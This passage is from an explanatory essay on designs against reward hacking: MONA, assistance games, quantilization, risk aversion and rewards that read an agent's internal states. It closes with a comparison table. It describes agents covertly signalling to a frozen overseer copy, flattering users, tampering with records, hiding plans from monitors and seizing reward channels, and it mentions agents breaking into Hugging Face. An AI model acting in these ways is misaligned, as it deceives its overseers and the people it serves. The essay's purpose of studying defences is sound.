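MONA depends on the overseer not using the actual outcome. Farquhar and colleagues tried an alternative in the loan task. A frozen copy of the model made a decision from each rewritten application, and its result served as approval. The model being trained soon learned to signal the applicant's nationality to the copy, again through tone.

This result puts MONA in direct conflict with grounded reward. Silver and Sutton want consequences to determine the reward, whereas Farquhar and colleagues want approval to come from a prediction, because rewarding outcomes can reinforce a plan that the overseer never understood. They concede that this has a drawback. In 2016, AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would be very unlikely to learn such a move, since no overseer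 would have approved of it. The tutor would likewise be unlikely to learn to use the phone call to Bologna if its teacher couldn't see the point of it.

The loss is smaller if the overseer is good, and during training she can take her time, consult colleagues or commission research. The tutor could also explain to her why it wants the learner to phone a grocer, but Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent allowed to argue for its actions can more easily mislead her within a single step.

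MONA does not protect against tactics that earn reward within one step, including flattery that a learner enjoys at once. The designer therefore has to make the steps small enough to judge. If each step is one message, the tutor has no incentive to begin a slow campaign to lower the learner's standards, but if each step is a whole lesson, the campaign can take place within it. Shorter steps are safer, but they leave more of the planning to the overseer.

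In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought developers could still detect and fix reward hacking before it did serious harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face eighteen months later.

### Treating people as evidence

In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a setup researchers now call an assistance game. A person and an agent act in the same environment and share one reward function, but only the person knows what it is, so the agent has to infer it from the person's behaviour.

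Suppose the tutor thinks the learner is equally likely to want drills or conversation. The kind of lesson she wants is worth 1 and the other kind 0. If the tutor asks her neutrally, she answers truthfully and it can expect a reward of 1. If it first praises conversation so warmly that she would say "conversation" in either case, it learns nothing from her answer and can expect only 0.5, so it does better by not influencing her answer.

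This works only if what she wants is a fixed fact that the tutor can't influence. Otherwise the tutor could choose its own goal, like the child who decides which parent to ask.

The tutor also needs an accurate model of her. Suppose it is unsure whether she wants flattering lessons, and assumes that she smiles after 90% of the lessons she wants and 20% of the others. In fact, she smiles after 90% of flattering lessons whether she wants them or not. If the tutor starts from even odds, it will be 99% sure that she wants flattery after she smiles at three flattering lessons, so it will keep flattering her. With an accurate model, it would have stayed at 50%.

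More data won't always correct such a mistake. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which an agent always misreads a person's action in one state. The agent's observations fit two explanations equally well, that the person prefers that state or that the agent's perception is faulty there, and no other state provides evidence. If the agent considers the fault less likely than the preference, it stays in that state permanently and does as badly as possible. This case needed a more elaborate set-up than the shower example, so assistance games may be less vulnerable than ordinary reinforcement learning.

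### Imitation, quantilization and caution

Cohen's argument that an advanced agent would take control of its reward assumes that the agent plans to get as much reward as it can. A designer can try to make the agent maximise less strongly without changing the reward.

An imitator doesn't choose actions for their reward. In REALab, agents trained to copy a demonstrator tampered in 8% of episodes and earned an average of 14.0, close to the best result. But they had learned from demonstrations they couldn't corrupt. When the demonstrations had to pass through the blocks, the imitators did much worse. Uesato and colleagues attribute this mostly to how they had built the blocks. An imitator is also unlikely to find strategies that its teachers don't know. If it copies people closely, it may also copy their ways of getting round a test.

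Jessica Taylor's quantilization is a compromise between imitating people and maximising reward. The agent considers actions that a person might ordinarily take, ranks them by expected reward and picks at random from the best. Suppose human teachers would alter a record in 1 lesson out of 10,000. If altering it earns the highest reward, a maximiser would do it every time, while a tutor that picks from the best 1% of the teachers' actions would do it at most 1 time in 100.

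A 1 in 100 chance of alteration in each lesson still amounts to an 87% chance of at least one alteration over 200 lessons. Picking from the best 10% would lower this to 18%, but the lessons would be worse. Quantilization thus makes the designer trade quality against safety. It also relies on harmful actions being rare among ordinary ones, which seems plausible for breaking into a database but much less plausible for flattery, since human teachers flatter their pupils all the time.

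Everitt and colleagues derive a guarantee for a version that picks at random among states with a high observed reward. They assume that high rewards are common and that the agent can stay in any state it likes. If at most $q$ out of $N$ states are corrupt, the agent's average loss of true reward per step is at most

$$1 - \Big(1 - \sqrt{q/N}\Big)^2$$

on a scale from 0 to 1. With one corrupt state in a thousand, this is about 0.06, while a maximiser can lose nearly 1. In their gridworld, an ordinary agent spent almost all its time on a tile with a falsely high reward, and the quantilizing agent often stayed on a genuine one. They also define a version for more realistic environments, but say that it needs too much data and computation to be practical.

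Risk aversion may deter an agent from trying to seize control of its reward, but only while honest work is the safer option. Suppose honest work brings 50 points for certain, and an attempt to seize the reward channel brings 100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing. An agent that maximises expected reward makes the attempt. One that maximises the expected square root of its reward doesn't, because honest work is worth about 7.1 to it and the attempt 6. But if the school might cancel the course, so that honest work brings 100 or nothing with equal probability, honest work is worth only 5 and the risk-averse agent makes the attempt too. Risk aversion could even become a motive for seeking control of the reward channel, since that control would protect the agent from cancelled courses and much else.

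### Rewards that read internal states

Byrnes suspects that a reward based only on outward behaviour will teach a capable agent to avoid getting caught. He is looking for reward functions that also depend on what the agent is thinking, and takes human social drives as his model. A person may feel bad when she imagines stealing a friend's wallet, even if she is sure nobody would find out. Similarly, a tutor could lose reward for planning to alter a record, before altering it.

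Somebody would first have to find the plan inside the agent. The shortcut pattern that Wu and Tang found in small language models is mildly encouraging, but they only observed it. If training penalised the pattern, a model might stop rewriting tests, or it might keep rewriting them without showing the pattern, just as the REALab agent learned to move the blocks without alerting the detector. Farquhar and colleagues compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria to multiply.

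A thought can also be hard to judge even after someone finds it. A tutor that checks the school's records for fraud has to think about how people alter them, and it shouldn't lose reward for doing so. Further training can also make readings of the agent's thoughts inaccurate, as it can with rewards based on an agent's beliefs. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to write a reward function that overcomes these difficulties, and the proposal remains a research programme.

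### Designs and problems

The table compares how each design handles gaming, tampering and the agent's influence over its teachers. It includes Schmidhuber's remedy for agents that would otherwise rewrite their reward, which is to evaluate by the present reward function.

| Design | Specification gaming | Reward tampering | Feedback influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation by the present reward function | Not addressed | Prevents changes to the function for higher reward, but not false inputs | Not addressed |
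| Decoupled approval | Only where the supervisor sees the flaw | Removes the incentive if tampering affects all feedback equally | Removes it only on the same condition |
| Feedback about other situations | Only where another source reveals the flaw | Exposes false readings if enough sources are sound | Fails if people are wrong everywhere |
| Boxed agent | Not addressed | Removes the incentive to seek control outside the room | Operator remains exposed |
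| MONA | Prevents plans of several steps | Prevents plans of several steps | Prevents slow influence, but not immediate flattery |
| Assistance games | Helps if the agent treats its score as evidence | Helps if the agent can recognise false evidence | Helps if her goal is fixed and the model of her is right |
| Quantilization | Less frequent if rare among ordinary actions | Less frequent if rare among ordinary actions | Little help, because flattery is common |
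| Rewards that read internal states | Possible in principle | Possible in principle, if the agent can't fool the reading | Possible in principle, but only if the agent plans it |
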